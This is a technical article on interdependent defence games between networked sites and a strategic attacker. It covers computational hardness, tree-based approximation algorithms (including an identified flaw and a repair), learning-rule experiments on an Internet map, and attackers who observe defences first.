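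For games with both kinds of site, Chan and Ortiz used a reduction from another version of the clause problem, in which each clause needs at least one true entry and some clauses contain only negated variables. They represented each clause by a follower, and each variable by two free riders, one for the variable and one for its negation. A clause site invests if at least one of the free riders for its entries does. A free rider invests if at least one of its neighbours has not. Every clause site must invest in a pure equilibrium. If one did not, the free riders for its entries would invest, and its best response would then be to invest. Each variable's two sites must make opposite choices. A pure equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the clauses have a solution.

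The case with only free riders is the closest to the single-attack game, whose sites-game has no followers. Chan and Ortiz left open how hard it is to decide whether a game with only free riders has a pure equilibrium, and a known result about graphs shows that it is NP-complete. Suppose security costs so much that each site invests if none of its parents does, but not otherwise. In a pure equilibrium, no investing site has an investing parent, and every other site has at least one. Graph theorists call such a set of investing sites a kernel, and deciding whether a directed graph has one is NP-complete. The same construction works in the sites-game when α is below 1, with suitable costs and attack probabilities.

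## Dynamic programming on tree-shaped networks

When α is below 1, a network with loops has no obvious site from which to start solving the game. In 2015, Chan and Ortiz published a method for tree-shaped networks, and *Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* described it in more detail in 2017. Both papers present it as an FPTAS, a method that finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of sites and in 1/ε. The published version has an error and may return a result that is far from an equilibrium. A modified version avoids the error and still runs in polynomial time.

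The method uses dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into smaller ones, solves each once and stores the answers in tables for reuse.

### Why a tree is easier to solve

In a directed tree, one site (the root) has no parent, and every other site has exactly one. Sites without children are leaves. Chan and Ortiz had supply chains in mind, and the 2017 paper adds power distribution, where lines branch out from a substation and do not rejoin. A tree suits the distribution side of a supply chain, where a factory supplies several warehouses and each warehouse supplies its own shops, but not the assembly side, where a factory with five suppliers has five parents.

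Suppose ten sites each choose an investment probability from eleven values (0, 0.1, ..., 1). Together they have 11¹⁰ combinations, or about 26 billion. But in a tree, each site's cost depends only on its own choice and its parent's, so each of the nine links has 121 possible pairs of choices. Tables with 1,089 entries in total can therefore record which choices are compatible.

If the attacker's strategy is fixed, even these tables are unnecessary. The root has no parent, so its best choice depends only on its own risk of a direct strike. Once the root has chosen, its children can choose, then their children, and so on, so a single pass from the root to the leaves finds an equilibrium of the sites-game. The same pass finds an exact equilibrium in the chance version of the game. The 2017 paper suggests that its approximation scheme could be adapted to that version, but no approximation is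 needed on a directed tree.

So on a tree, the difficulty comes entirely from the attacker.

### Earlier algorithms for trees

Michael Kearns, Michael Littman and Satinder Singh introduced graphical games and the TreeNash algorithm in 2001. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on its own choice and those of its neighbours in a network. TreeNash starts at the leaves of a tree. For each pair of strategies that a player and its parent might use, it records whether the players below could complete an approximate equilibrium. When a player has several children, TreeNash tries the combinations of their strategies, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of neighbours.

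The algorithm considers only probabilities on a grid, such as multiples of 0.01. The original analysis required about 2ᵏ/ε grid points for each player, where k is the size of the largest neighbourhood. Ortiz (2014), in *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games*, showed that about k/ε points are enough. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the number of points falls from 10,240 to 100, ignoring constants. For a fixed ε, the running time of TreeNash falls from about 2^(k²) to about kᵏ. Ortiz first derived this result in an unpublished note in 2002, and Constantinos Daskalakis and Christos Papadimitriou independently rediscovered it about five years later.

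*FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (Ortiz and Irfan, 2016) removed the exponential dependence on k for games in which a player's payoff is a sum of parts, one for each neighbour. Its algorithm adds the children one at a time and keeps only a running total of the player's expected payoff, rounded to a grid.

Suppose a player has 20 children with 11 possible strategies each. Their strategies can be combined in 11²⁰ ways, or about 7 × 10²⁰. But if the running total can take only 1,000 rounded values, the algorithm tries 11 strategies with each of 1,000 totals, once for each child. This takes 220,000 steps for each strategy of the player itself.

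### Why these algorithms cannot handle the attacker

The attacker can strike any site, which makes it a neighbour of every site in the game's graph. Any two linked sites then form a loop with the attacker, so the graph is no longer a tree once the attacker is included.

Earlier tree algorithms also assume that the game's description lists each player's payoff for every combination of its neighbours' choices. An algorithm can be efficient relative to such a list and still be very slow, because the list grows exponentially with the number of neighbours. With 100 sites, the attacker's list would have 101 × 2¹⁰⁰ entries. An interdependent defence game can be described with only a few numbers for each site and link, and an FPTAS has to be efficient relative to this shorter description.

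Ortiz and Irfan's algorithm avoids the long list, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of actions a player has. A site has two actions, while the attacker has n + 1. Ortiz (2020) points out in *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games*, the journal version of the 2014 paper, that a naive use of the tree algorithms would need tables of exponential size. With ten sites and probabilities in steps of 0.01, the attacker has about 47 trillion mixed strategies, too many for a table with a row for each.

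Chan and Ortiz avoided this by using the fact that only the probabilities of an attack on a site and on its parent directly affect that site's best choice. The other attack probabilities matter only because they must all add up to no more than 1. The tables therefore need to include only the attack probabilities for the site and its parent, and the total probability that the attacker has already assigned.

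### How fine the grid has to be

Ortiz's theorem covers a broad class of games that includes the single-attack game. If the grid is fine enough, rounding every probability in any exact equilibrium to the nearest grid point gives an ε-equilibrium. An exact equilibrium always exists, so such a grid contains at least one ε-equilibrium.

The proof relies on a player's expected payoff changing in proportion to any one probability when the others stay the same. Rounding therefore has only a small effect on how much a player could gain by changing its strategy. The effects of rounding several neighbours' probabilities can add up, so larger neighbourhoods need finer grids.

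Each player's payoffs must first be rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that ε means the same thing for every player. An ε of 0.1 means that no player can gain more than a tenth of the difference between its best and worst possible outcomes. For a tree with n sites, the 2017 paper uses grids whose size is proportional to 1/ε for each site's investment probability and n²/ε for each attack probability. With ten sites and ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors, this gives 10 points for each investment probability and 1,000 for each attack probability.

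The theorem guarantees an ε-equilibrium close to every exact equilibrium, but Ortiz notes that an ε-equilibrium may have no exact equilibrium nearby. In the three-site example where security costs 10, suppose that the sites invest with probabilities 0.77, 0.6 and 0.5 and the attacker strikes nobody. The attacker cannot gain by changing strategy. Site 1 could save 7.7 by giving up security, which is about 15% of its worst possible cost of 50. The other two sites could each save less than 13%. Full deterrence is therefore a 0.16-equilibrium of this game, although in the only exact equilibrium the attacker strikes 65% of the time.

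More generally, if every site's investment threshold is at most ε, the state in which every site invests and nobody attacks is an ε-equilibrium. We can therefore learn little about deterrence from an approximate equilibrium unless ε is well below the thresholds. In a network of 1,000 sites with thresholds of 0.05 each, even an ε of 0.05 would be too large.

### Two passes through a star

The simplest tree with several branches is a star, in which every site except the root is a leaf. The algorithm of Chan and Ortiz first works up from the leaves to the root:

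1. Pick a grid value for the root's investment probability and another for the probability of an attack on it.
2. For the first leaf, try every pair of investment and attack probabilities. Discard the pairs in which the leaf could lower its cost by more than ε by changing its investment. For each attack probability, record the remaining pair that gives the attacker the highest payoff.
3. Add the second leaf. For each total attack probability that the two leaves could share, record the division and the investments that give the attacker the highest combined payoff. Do the same for each further leaf.
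4. Add the attacker's payoff from the root, provided that the root's own investment is within ε of its best response.
5. Repeat all this for every other pair of values at the root, and keep the result with the highest payoff overall.

Here, the attacker's payoff from a site is the expected loss at that site, including losses from transferred attacks, minus the expected cost of striking it.

The second pass goes back down the tree to recover the strategies. The best result gives the root's strategy and the total attack probability assigned to the leaves. The table entry for that total gives the last leaf's strategy and the total left for the other leaves. That remaining total determines the next entry to look up, and the process repeats back to the first leaf.

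The three-site example is a star with site 1 as the root. Suppose security costs 10, α is 1, site 1 does not invest, and the attacker strikes site 1 with probability 0.2. If attack probabilities vary in steps of 0.05 and each leaf makes an exact best response, the first pass gives these results for the two leaves.

| Total attack probability for sites 2 and 3 | Best division (site 2, site 3) | Attacker's payoff from sites 2 and 3 |
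|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0 | 13.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 | 17.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.2, 0.25 | 18.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2, 0.3 or 0.25, 0.25 | 7.2 |

The payoff of 7.2 in the first row comes entirely from attacks that start at site 1 and transfer. The payoff rises until both leaves reach their thresholds of 0.2 and 0.25. After that, at least one leaf always invests, so attacks on it are wasted.

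A leaf at its threshold is indifferent between investing and not investing, and the algorithm selects not investing because that maximizes the attacker's payoff. Site 1 itself adds 10 − 4 = 6, bringing the attacker's total to 24.2. No other strategy at the root gives the attacker a higher payoff.

### From a star to a tree

In a larger tree, a site with its own branch may take the place of a leaf. The algorithm must finish the table for that branch before adding the site to its parent's table. The site's entry then also includes how much attack probability the attacker has assigned within that branch. The parent needs no other information about its grandchildren, because their costs do not depend on the parent's choice.

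The published running times are as follows, leaving out constants.

| Network | Published bound | Ten sites, ε = 0.1 | Ten sites, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (2015) | n³/ε⁴ | 10⁷ steps | 10¹¹ steps |
| Star (2017) | n⁹/ε⁶ | 10¹⁵ steps | 10²¹ steps |
| Tree (2017) | n¹¹/ε⁷ | 10¹⁸ steps | 10²⁵ steps |

At a billion steps per second, 10¹⁸ steps would take about 32 years. The bounds are polynomial, as the definition of an FPTAS requires, but an algorithm that really took this long would be useless even for a small supply chain.

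The bound for trees comes from counting the combinations that the algorithm might try at each of the n links. There are two investment probabilities, for the parent and the child, with about 1/ε values each. There are also five quantities on the attacker's grid, with about n²/ε values each:

- the probability of an attack on the parent;
- the probability of an attack on the child;
- the total assigned within the child's branch;
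- the running total before adding the child;
- the running total after adding the child.

Multiplying these gives n × (1/ε)² × (n²/ε)⁵, or n¹¹/ε⁷. But the last of the five is the sum of the three before it, so the algorithm does not have to try its values separately. This reduces the bound to n⁹/ε⁶ for trees and n⁷/ε⁵ for stars.

The algorithm looks much faster on a chain, in which each site has at most one child, partly because the 2015 paper uses a coarser grid for the attacker, with about n/ε points. The paper's step count also leaves out the total attack probability already assigned, and covers only the investment and attack probabilities of a site and its parent. The algorithm needs that total because it could otherwise keep a partial solution that leaves too little probability for more valuable targets further down the chain. Including it would raise the bound to n⁴/ε⁵, or 10⁹ steps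 for ten sites at ε = 0.1.

### What the published algorithm actually finds

The following test and the repair after it are new, unpublished working.

Chan and Ortiz argue that the attacker has no reason to change its strategy once the algorithm finishes, because the algorithm has already maximised the attacker's payoff. But the algorithm compares only combinations in which every site responds well to the attack. In an equilibrium, the attacker must be unable to gain by switching to any other target while the sites' strategies stay fixed. Many of these switches would give some site a reason to change its investment, so the algorithm never evaluates them.

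In the three-site example, when security costs 10, the algorithm returns attack probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.25, and no site invests. Each site is indifferent between investing and not investing, so none would gain by switching. The attacker's payoff is 24.2, but with no site investing, it could get 66 by striking site 1 for certain. The algorithm leaves out this option because site 1 would invest if it were certain of an attack.

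The attacker could therefore gain 41.8 by changing its strategy, which is nearly half the range of its payoffs in this game (−20 to 66). Allowing the sites a tolerance of ε = 0.1 does not improve the result much. The algorithm then raises the attack probabilities to about 0.3, 0.3 and 0.35, still with no investment, and the attacker could gain 35% of its range by switching to site 1. The 2017 definition of an ε-equilibrium allows a gain of at most 10%.

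The true equilibrium has the same attack probabilities as the algorithm's result, but the sites invest with probabilities 0.77, 0.6 and 0.5, and the attacker's payoff is zero. When security costs 20, the algorithm again finds the correct attack probabilities (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2), but it wrongly has no site investing and gives the attacker a payoff of 42.4 instead of 20.

This agreement is specific to α = 1, where both the equilibrium and the algorithm assign attack probability to the most valuable targets first, up to each site's threshold. When α is lower, the algorithm's attack probabilities can be wrong too. With α = 0.5 and security at 10, the algorithm gives 0.2, 0.16 and 0.21, while the equilibrium has 0.2, 0.19 and 0.24. The algorithm assumes that site 1 never invests, which would expose sites 2 and 3 to more transferred attacks, so they would start to invest at a lower risk of a direct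 strike.

The algorithm approximately finds the attacker's best commitment, which is the strategy an attacker would choose if it could announce its attack probabilities in advance and stick to them, and if indifferent sites did whatever suited the attacker. The result is still useful as a worst-case estimate of the attacker's payoff. In every exact equilibrium the sites respond optimally to the attack, so apart from rounding, no equilibrium can give the attacker more than the algorithm does. In the three-site example, however, the estimate is 24.2 when the true payoff is zero.

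Later papers do not correct the error. The 2017 paper repeats the algorithm and the argument for it. Ortiz and Irfan mention the 2015 algorithm only to say that it uses a similar idea. In 2020, Ortiz still describes it as an FPTAS.

### A repair

The repaired algorithm does not maximise the attacker's payoff. It starts by guessing the payoff v that the attacker would get in equilibrium, and then looks for strategies that satisfy four conditions:

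- every site's investment is within ε of its best response;
- no site is worth more than v + ε to the attacker;
- the attacker strikes only sites that are worth at least v − ε;
- the attacker leaves some chance of no attack only if v is at most ε.

The attacker's payoff is then at least v − ε, and no other strategy would give it more than v + ε, so it can gain at most 2ε by switching. To get an ε-equilibrium, the algorithm can use ε/2 in place of ε. Since v is a single number, the algorithm can try each value on a grid.

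These conditions require more information in the tables. The value of striking site i is

(1 − x_i)(p̂_iL_i + t_i) − C⁰_i,

where t_i is the expected damage from transfers to i's children if i is unprotected. Each child j adds q̂_ij(1 − (1 − α_j)x_j)L_j to this total, so the algorithm cannot check the value of a parent until it has chosen the investments of all its children. Trying every combination would take exponential time. The running total of Ortiz and Irfan solves this problem. The algorithm adds the children one at a time and stores the rounded value of t_i so far, alongside the attack probability assigned so far. After the last child, it checks whether i meets the conditions on its value and then no longer needs t_i.

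In the three-site example with α = 0.5 and a security cost of 10, the guess v = 0 leads to the correct equilibrium. Sites 2 and 3 invest with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, so site 2 adds 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14 to the transfer total and site 3 adds 0.2 × 0.75 × 80 = 12. When the algorithm checks the value of site 1, the total of 26 is the only information it needs about the children's investments. The attack probabilities add up to 0.63, and the attacker can refrain from attacking with the remaining probability of 0.37 because v is zero.

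A guess of v = 10 fails. The attack probabilities cannot exceed the thresholds, which add up to 0.65, so the attacker would have to strike nobody at least 35% of the time. Striking nobody gives a payoff of zero, while a strike would give 10.

The polynomial bound survives. Each child's contribution to t_i adds a small rounding error, so a site with many children needs a finer grid for the total, with up to about n/ε points. There are about 1/ε guesses for v. With the grids of the 2017 paper, and without trying the redundant fifth quantity, the running time is at most about

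n × (1/ε)² × (n²/ε)⁴ × (n/ε) × (1/ε) = n¹⁰/ε⁸.

For ten sites at ε = 0.1, this is again 10¹⁸ steps. Most of this comes from the attacker's grid, which can be much coarser.

### A coarser grid for the attacker

Ortiz's theorem covers many kinds of game and is not tailored to this one. Read strictly, its formula would require a finer grid for the sites than the 2017 paper uses. Each site affects the attacker's payoff, which has a separate part for every site and link, and the formula adds up the possible rounding errors in all these parts. But the attacker strikes at most one site, so these errors cannot all occur together.

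We can get a better result directly by taking an exact equilibrium and rounding each site's investment probability to the nearest grid point. The value of striking a site depends only on investment at that site and its children. However many sites there are, rounding changes this value, measured as a share of the attacker's payoff range, by at most the distance between two grid points.

The next step rounds the attack probabilities. It leaves the probability at zero for every site that the attacker does not strike, and rounds the others up or down so that they and the probability of no attack still add up to 1. Each site's cost depends only on its own attack probability and its parent's, so rounding changes the sites' incentives very little. The attacker was indifferent among all the options it was using, so it loses nothing when probability moves from one of them to another.

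A number of grid points proportional to 1/ε is therefore enough for the attack probabilities as well as for the investments. The running time of the repaired algorithm falls to about

n × (1/ε)² × (1/ε)⁴ × (n/ε) × (1/ε) = n²/ε⁸.

If no site has more than a fixed number of children, the factor n/ε for the transfer total becomes 1/ε, and the running time grows linearly with n.

| Algorithm for trees | Bound | Ten sites, ε = 0.1 | 1,000 sites, ε = 0.01 |
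|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2017 | n¹¹/ε⁷ | 10¹⁸ steps | 10⁴⁷ steps |
| Repaired, same grids | n¹⁰/ε⁸ | 10¹⁸ steps | 10⁴⁶ steps |
| Repaired, coarser grid for the attacker | n²/ε⁸ | 10¹⁰ steps | 10²² steps |

The last version would be feasible for ten sites at ε = 0.1 if the constants were small. They may be large, because ε has to cover several rounding errors at once, and doubling the number of points on all eight grids would multiply the running time by 256. The high power of 1/ε is now the main obstacle. Large networks tend to have small investment thresholds in any equilibrium worth studying, and ε has to be smaller than those thresholds to distinguish partial from full deterrence.

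The claim that an FPTAS exists for directed trees appears correct, although the published algorithm does not prove it. The sorting algorithm is still far better when α is 1.

The method may extend beyond trees. Chan and Ortiz left open the case of networks without directed loops in which sites can have several parents, if the network is suitably narrow. Ortiz wrote in 2020 that the method extends easily to networks of bounded treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. Any such extension would need the same repair, as well as larger tables, because a site's best response would depend on several parents' strategies at once. The Internet map that Chan and colleagues used has nearly four times as many links as a tree of the same size, so they turned to methods without a guarantee.

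## Learning rules tested on a map of the Internet

The Internet consists of tens of thousands of networks, known as autonomous systems. Internet providers, universities and large companies run them, and each decides how to secure its own. Chan and colleagues used a map of these systems to build very large interdependent defence games with α close to zero. They searched for equilibria with learning rules, which start from arbitrary strategies and repeatedly adjust them. Such a rule may never reach an equilibrium, but researchers can easily check how much each player could still gain by changing its strategy.

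### A real map with invented risks

The map came from DIMES, a project in which volunteers ran measurement software on their own computers. Shavitt and Shir explain in *DIMES* that the project needed observers in thousands of places because some links are visible only from inside one of the two networks they connect. For example, two small providers in the same region may have a direct link for their own customers and not announce it to the larger providers that connect them to the rest of the world.

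Even so, DIMES missed many links. It found about 43,000 over three months in 2005 but missed another 21,000 that appeared in public routing data, according to *MEDUSA*, a study of the Internet's structure based on DIMES data.

The games use the DIMES map of March 2010, which has 27,106 sites and 100,402 directed links. Of these sites, 683 have no links. Chan and colleagues seem to have swapped two figures when they report that 76.93% of sites have no parents and 2.59% have no children. In one equilibrium they describe, the attacker's 1,780 targets have only about 12 children in total, so well over 2.59% of sites must have no children. They also give the map's diameter as 6,253, which is implausible for a diameter but is exactly the number of sites with children if 76.93% have none.

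The Internet has since grown. Huston (2026), in *BGP in 2025*, counted about 77,900 autonomous systems in January 2026, of which 66,500 were at the edge and carried no traffic between other networks.

Chan and colleagues made up the security parameters. A link on the map shows that two networks exchange traffic, but not how likely a break-in at one is to spread to the other, or what it would cost. They fixed the values in one game and used random values in several others. The ranges in the table assume that they drew each random value separately.

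| Parameter | Fixed game | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss, L | 600 million | 100 million to 1.1 billion |
| Cost of security, C | 600,000 | 100,000 to 1.1 million |
| Transfer vulnerability, α | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 |
| Attacker's cost of a strike, C⁰ | 1 million | 1 million |
| p̂ at a site with children | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.74 |
| Sum of q̂ over its children | 0.23 | 0.16 to 0.30 |
| p̂ at a site without children | 0.9 | 0.9 |

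A site's transfer risk is divided among its children, and children with more links get a larger share. At every site, p̂ and the q̂ values add up to 0.9, so a strike has a 90% chance of causing harm if neither the site nor any of its children has security.

### Gradient dynamics

The first learning rule is best-response gradient dynamics. Each player repeatedly moves its strategy in the direction that would improve its own result, and moves further when there is more to gain:

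1. Give each site a random probability of investing, and the attacker a random set of attack probabilities.
2. For each site, work out the expected cost with security, M_i(1), and without it, M_i(0), given what everyone else is doing. Change the site's investment from x_i to x_i − 10[M_i(1) − M_i(0)].
3. For each possible target, compare the value of striking it, U_i, with the attacker's current expected payoff, U. Change the attack probability from y_i to y_i + 10[U_i − U].
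4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with all players moving at once, until nobody could gain more than ε by changing strategy.

Costs and payoffs are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and all probabilities have to stay within their limits.

In the fixed game, a childless site can lose at most 540 million on average (0.9 × 600 million). If it faces no risk, giving up security saves it 600,000, or 0.0011 on the rescaled range. Its probability of investing then falls by 0.011 per round, so it takes about 90 rounds to go from always investing to never investing. The attacker adjusts much faster. If a target's payoff exceeds the attacker's current payoff by a tenth of the payoff range, the formula adds 1 to the probability of attacking that target, enough to raise it from 0 to 1 in one round.

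In *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, first presented in 2000, Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013) analysed this kind of rule for two players with two choices each. They proved that if the steps are small enough, the strategies either settle at an equilibrium or keep circling. If they circle, each player's average payoff still approaches its payoff in some equilibrium.

If an attacker faced a single site, their strategies would circle, because each side's best choice keeps changing in response to the other's. With a fixed step size, each move overshoots slightly, so the circle widens. The theorem of Singh and colleagues doesn't cover games with many players. Even if it did, it would offer little reassurance here, because the Internet games use a fixed step and take the final strategies rather than average payoffs.

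*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) shows more generally that, for some games, no learning rule in a broad class can have equilibria as its only possible end points. Accepting approximate equilibria does not remove the problem.

The rule worked well at first. Chan and colleagues ran it ten times for each value of ε from 0.001 to 0.009, with a limit of 2,000 iterations per run. Each iteration took one to two seconds. Their fitted curves for the number of iterations needed were 0.00003/ε^2.547 for the fixed game and 0.0291/ε^1.589 for the random ones. Halving ε therefore multiplies the number of iterations by about six in the fixed game and three in the random games.

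| ε | Iterations, fixed game | Iterations, random games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 5 | 52 |
| 0.005 | 22 | 130 |
| 0.001 | 1,300 | 1,700 |

The last row, for ε = 0.001, is the least reliable because two of the ten runs on the fixed game and all ten on the random games reached the limit without finding an ε-equilibrium. (A footnote gives a total of six failures instead.) Chan and colleagues' conclusion that the rule can solve a game with 27,000 players in a few seconds holds only for the fixed game at the largest values of ε. At ε = 0.001, a successful run takes at least 20 minutes.

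### A hybrid rule

Chan and Ortiz introduced a faster rule in 2015, after noticing that in the approximate equilibria from gradient dynamics, the attacker strikes only the targets with the highest values. The new rule builds in this pattern. The attacker strikes each site with a probability proportional to exp(U_i/λ), where U_i is the rescaled value of striking it and λ is a small positive number. The same formula covers the option of not attacking.

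A smaller λ makes the attacker more selective. With λ = 0.001, a target worth 0.001 more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be struck, and one worth 0.01 more is about 22,000 times as likely. Attack probabilities can therefore differ greatly between targets of nearly equal value, which equilibrium often requires.

The formula gives the strategy that maximises the attacker's payoff plus λ times the strategy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads attacks. Entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of options, which is about 10.2 here. An attacker that follows the formula therefore gives up at most about 10.2λ in payoff compared with its true best response.

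The sites follow a simpler procedure:

1. Start with no site investing.
2. Calculate the attack probabilities from the formula.
3. Find every site that would gain from security, meaning that y_i p̂_i + (1 − α_i)r_i is greater than C_i/L_i, and raise its probability of investing by 0.001.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no site would gain from more security, or until the run reaches its iteration limit.

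When the procedure ends this way, no site wants to invest more, but some may want to invest less, because a site never lowers its investment even if its parents later become safer and pass on fewer attacks. Chan and Ortiz justified the one-sided test by checking 0.001-equilibria from gradient dynamics, where at least 98% of sites had no reason to invest more. If a game failed this check, they suggested running the procedure in reverse, starting with full investment and lowering it.

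Gradient dynamics and the hybrid rule were compared on ten random games. An iteration takes about a second under either rule, but the hybrid needed far fewer iterations, and the number hardly grew as ε fell. Gradient dynamics could not get below ε = 0.0009 in 10,000 iterations, or nearly three hours. The hybrid reached 0.0009 with λ = 0.001, and 0.0004 with λ = 0.0001. In some games, starting gradient dynamics from the hybrid's result lowered ε from 0.0009 or 0.001 to 0.0006.

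### The fixed game: nobody invests

In the fixed game, gradient dynamics consistently found exact equilibria. In all of them, no site invested and the attacker used one of two kinds of strategy. In the first, it could strike any site but was much more likely to strike about 1,000 of them. In the second, it chose its target from a small group, 1,780 of the 27,106 sites in a typical run. In both cases the most likely targets were on the fringe of the network, with few or no children. The 1,780 targets had an average of 0.0067 children each, compared with 3.96 for the other sites.

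Chan and colleagues found it interesting that every site was willing to risk an attack, but did not explain why. The explanation below and the later calculations about what the approximate equilibria mean are new and unpublished, and are based on their parameters.

All sites have the same possible loss, and p̂ and the q̂ values always add up to 0.9. If nobody invests, a strike on any site therefore does expected damage of 540 million, however many children the site has. The attacker gains 539 million wherever it strikes, so it is willing to spread its attacks in any way.

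A site goes without security if its risk is below C/L, which is 600,000 divided by 600 million, or 0.001. (This is a limit on the total risk that security would remove, so it differs slightly from the investment threshold, which also divides by p̂.) The limits of all 27,106 sites add up to about 27. The attacker strikes only once, with a 90% chance of doing harm, so the risks to all the sites add up to 0.9. The attacker can therefore easily spread the risk so that every site stays below its limit and none wants to pay for security.

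The main constraint on the attacker is that attacks can transfer between sites. If the attacker struck every site with equal probability, a well-connected site with about 120 parents that have no other children would receive enough transferred attacks to make security worthwhile. The attacker can avoid this by concentrating on childless sites, which cannot transfer attacks. Security is not worthwhile for a childless site at attack probabilities up to 0.001/0.9, or about 0.0011, so 900 such targets are enough for the attack probabilities to sum to 1. This is close to the roughly 1,000 likely targets that Chan and colleagues found.

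The learning rule probably also favours attacks on the fringe. The sites start with random levels of investment, and a child's security reduces the damage from striking its parent. Until investment disappears, a childless site is therefore worth more to the attacker than an equally protected site with children. Once nobody invests and every site's risk is below its limit, no player has a reason to change strategy and the rule stops. A great many attack strategies meet these conditions, so the two kinds that appeared may reflect the rule and its starting points more than the game.

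No exact equilibrium of the fixed game has any investment. The argument has three steps:

- A site invests only if its risk is at least 0.001. The risks add up to at most 0.9, so at most 900 sites can invest.
- There are far more than 900 childless sites, so at least one of them has no security. Striking it is worth 539 million, the most that any target can be worth.
- The attacker therefore strikes only sites that are also worth 539 million, which means that neither they nor their children ever invest. Any site that invested would face no risk at all, and so would do better to stop paying.

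The result depends heavily on the security cost that Chan and colleagues chose. The limits would add up to less than 0.9 only if security cost each site less than about 20,000, a thirtieth of the assumed price. More sites with the same costs and losses would make investment even harder to justify, since the limits for 77,900 sites would add up to 78.

The sites' choices also make sense collectively, because securing all of them would cost 16.3 billion and prevent a single attack with expected damage of 540 million. Real networks face many attacks, and their owners pay for security, so the fixed game is a poor guide to how much they should spend.

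### The random games: results that change with ε

In the random games, the possible losses differ, so the attacker prefers some targets to others. Chan and colleagues found that as they reduced ε, the attacker in the approximate equilibria struck more sites, each with a lower probability. At larger values of ε, most sites invested either almost always or almost never, while at smaller values more of them invested about half the time. The average numbers of parents and children among the targets also rose as ε fell. The hybrid rule produced similar patterns at even smaller values of ε, though these averages began to level off.

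*Interdependent Defense Games with Applications to Internet Security* examines one 0.005-equilibrium in detail. In it, 402 of the 27,106 sites had a nonzero probability of being struck. Together with their parents and children, these targets formed a network of 1,606 sites, 1,427 of them in a single connected cluster. A site's number of links was not strongly related to its probability of being struck or of investing.

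The number of targets grows as ε gets smaller largely because of how an ε-equilibrium is defined. In an exact equilibrium, the probability of a direct attack on a site that never invests cannot exceed the site's investment threshold. In an ε-equilibrium it can exceed the threshold by up to ε, because the site may pass up a gain of that size. The same attacker on the same network must therefore spread its attacks over more sites as ε falls. With the fixed game's threshold of 0.0011 for childless sites, the attacker needs at least 99 such targets at ε = 0.009, 164 at ε = 0.005, 474 at ε = 0.001 and 900 in an exact equilibrium. The random games have varied thresholds of a similar size.

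The levels of investment are also hard to interpret because gradient dynamics starts from random levels. In the fixed game at ε = 0.009, the rule stops after about five rounds. By then, a site that faced no risk and started with an investment probability of 0.7 would have fallen only to about 0.64, although the correct value is zero. The rule runs longer in the random games, but some of the reported investment may still be left over from the start. The hybrid rule gives better evidence because it starts every site at zero and raises investment only in response to risk.

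The sum of the risks also limits investment in the random games. If Chan and colleagues drew each value separately, at most about 13% of sites, or 3,500, can invest in an exact equilibrium. If they used a single draw for all of a site's values, C/L is always 0.001 and the limit is again 900 sites. Either way, partial investment cannot keep spreading to most of the network as ε gets smaller.

Chan and colleagues describe the rise in the targets' average number of links as the opposite of what the theory for α = 1 predicts, and suggest that the low values of α may be the cause. But that theory describes exact equilibria, and in these games extra children do not make a site more dangerous overall, because p̂ and the q̂ values always add up to 0.9. The average may rise simply because the attacker needs more targets and has to choose some beyond the fringe.

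### What an approximate equilibrium can hide

An ε of 0.005 is half a percent of the most a site can lose, and security costs much less than that. In the fixed game, a site that pays for security it does not need wastes between 0.0011 and 0.0015 of its worst expected loss. Full deterrence with every site investing is therefore an ε-equilibrium for any ε of 0.0015 or more, as it was in the three-site example at a much larger ε. In the exact equilibria of the same game, however, nobody invests and the attacker always strikes. Chan and colleagues tested nine values of ε, and at eight of them both outcomes are ε-equilibria.

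*A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) explains a stricter definition of an approximate equilibrium, which requires every choice that a player sometimes makes to be within ε of the player's best choice. This definition would not help here, because even full investment by a site that faces no risk is within 0.0015 of the best choice.

One possible check is to continue from an approximate equilibrium to an exact one. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (Blum, Shelton and Koller, 2011) describes an algorithm that can do this for games on networks, and it could be tried on smaller versions of the Internet games. It would also help to measure each site's possible gain relative to its cost of security rather than its largest possible loss. By that standard, the hybrid rule's best result is still imprecise, because in the fixed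 game an ε of 0.0004 would allow a childless site to waste 216,000, more than a third of its cost of full security.

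## How the results change with a different attacker

The attacker in the single-attack game chooses a target without seeing the defences, strikes at most once, and can rely on only one transfer. The sites know what a strike costs this attacker and what it hopes to gain. Some of the earlier results reverse in models that relax these assumptions. Worked examples below without a cited source are new, unpublished calculations.

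### An attacker who sees the defences first

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before responding. Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshal Service have planned patrols with tools based on such games. The attacker in these games knows how likely each target is to be protected, perhaps after weeks of watching, but not where the guards will be on a given day.

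In an example with two sites, neither site can pass an attack to the other. A strike on an unprotected site always succeeds and costs the site 100, and every strike costs the attacker 20. The attacker therefore breaks even by striking a site that invests with probability 0.8.

Suppose first that the attacker and both sites choose at the same time and security costs 30. Each site's investment threshold is 0.3, so the attacker strikes each site with probability 0.3 and neither site with probability 0.4. Each site invests with probability 0.8 and expects to pay 24 for security and lose 6 to attacks.

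If the attacker sees the investment probabilities before choosing, and stays away when it has nothing to gain, the sites again invest with probability 0.8, but the attacker never strikes. A site that cut its probability to 0.79 would save 0.3 on security but face an expected loss of 21, because the attacker would then be certain to strike it. The sites fully deter the attacker without a regulator, which is impossible when everyone chooses at the same time.

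| Cost of security | Attacker sees the defences | Each site's investment | Probability of an attack | Sites' total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 30 | Yes | 0.8 | 0 | 48 |
| 80 | No | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 80 | Yes | 0.8 | 0 | 128 |

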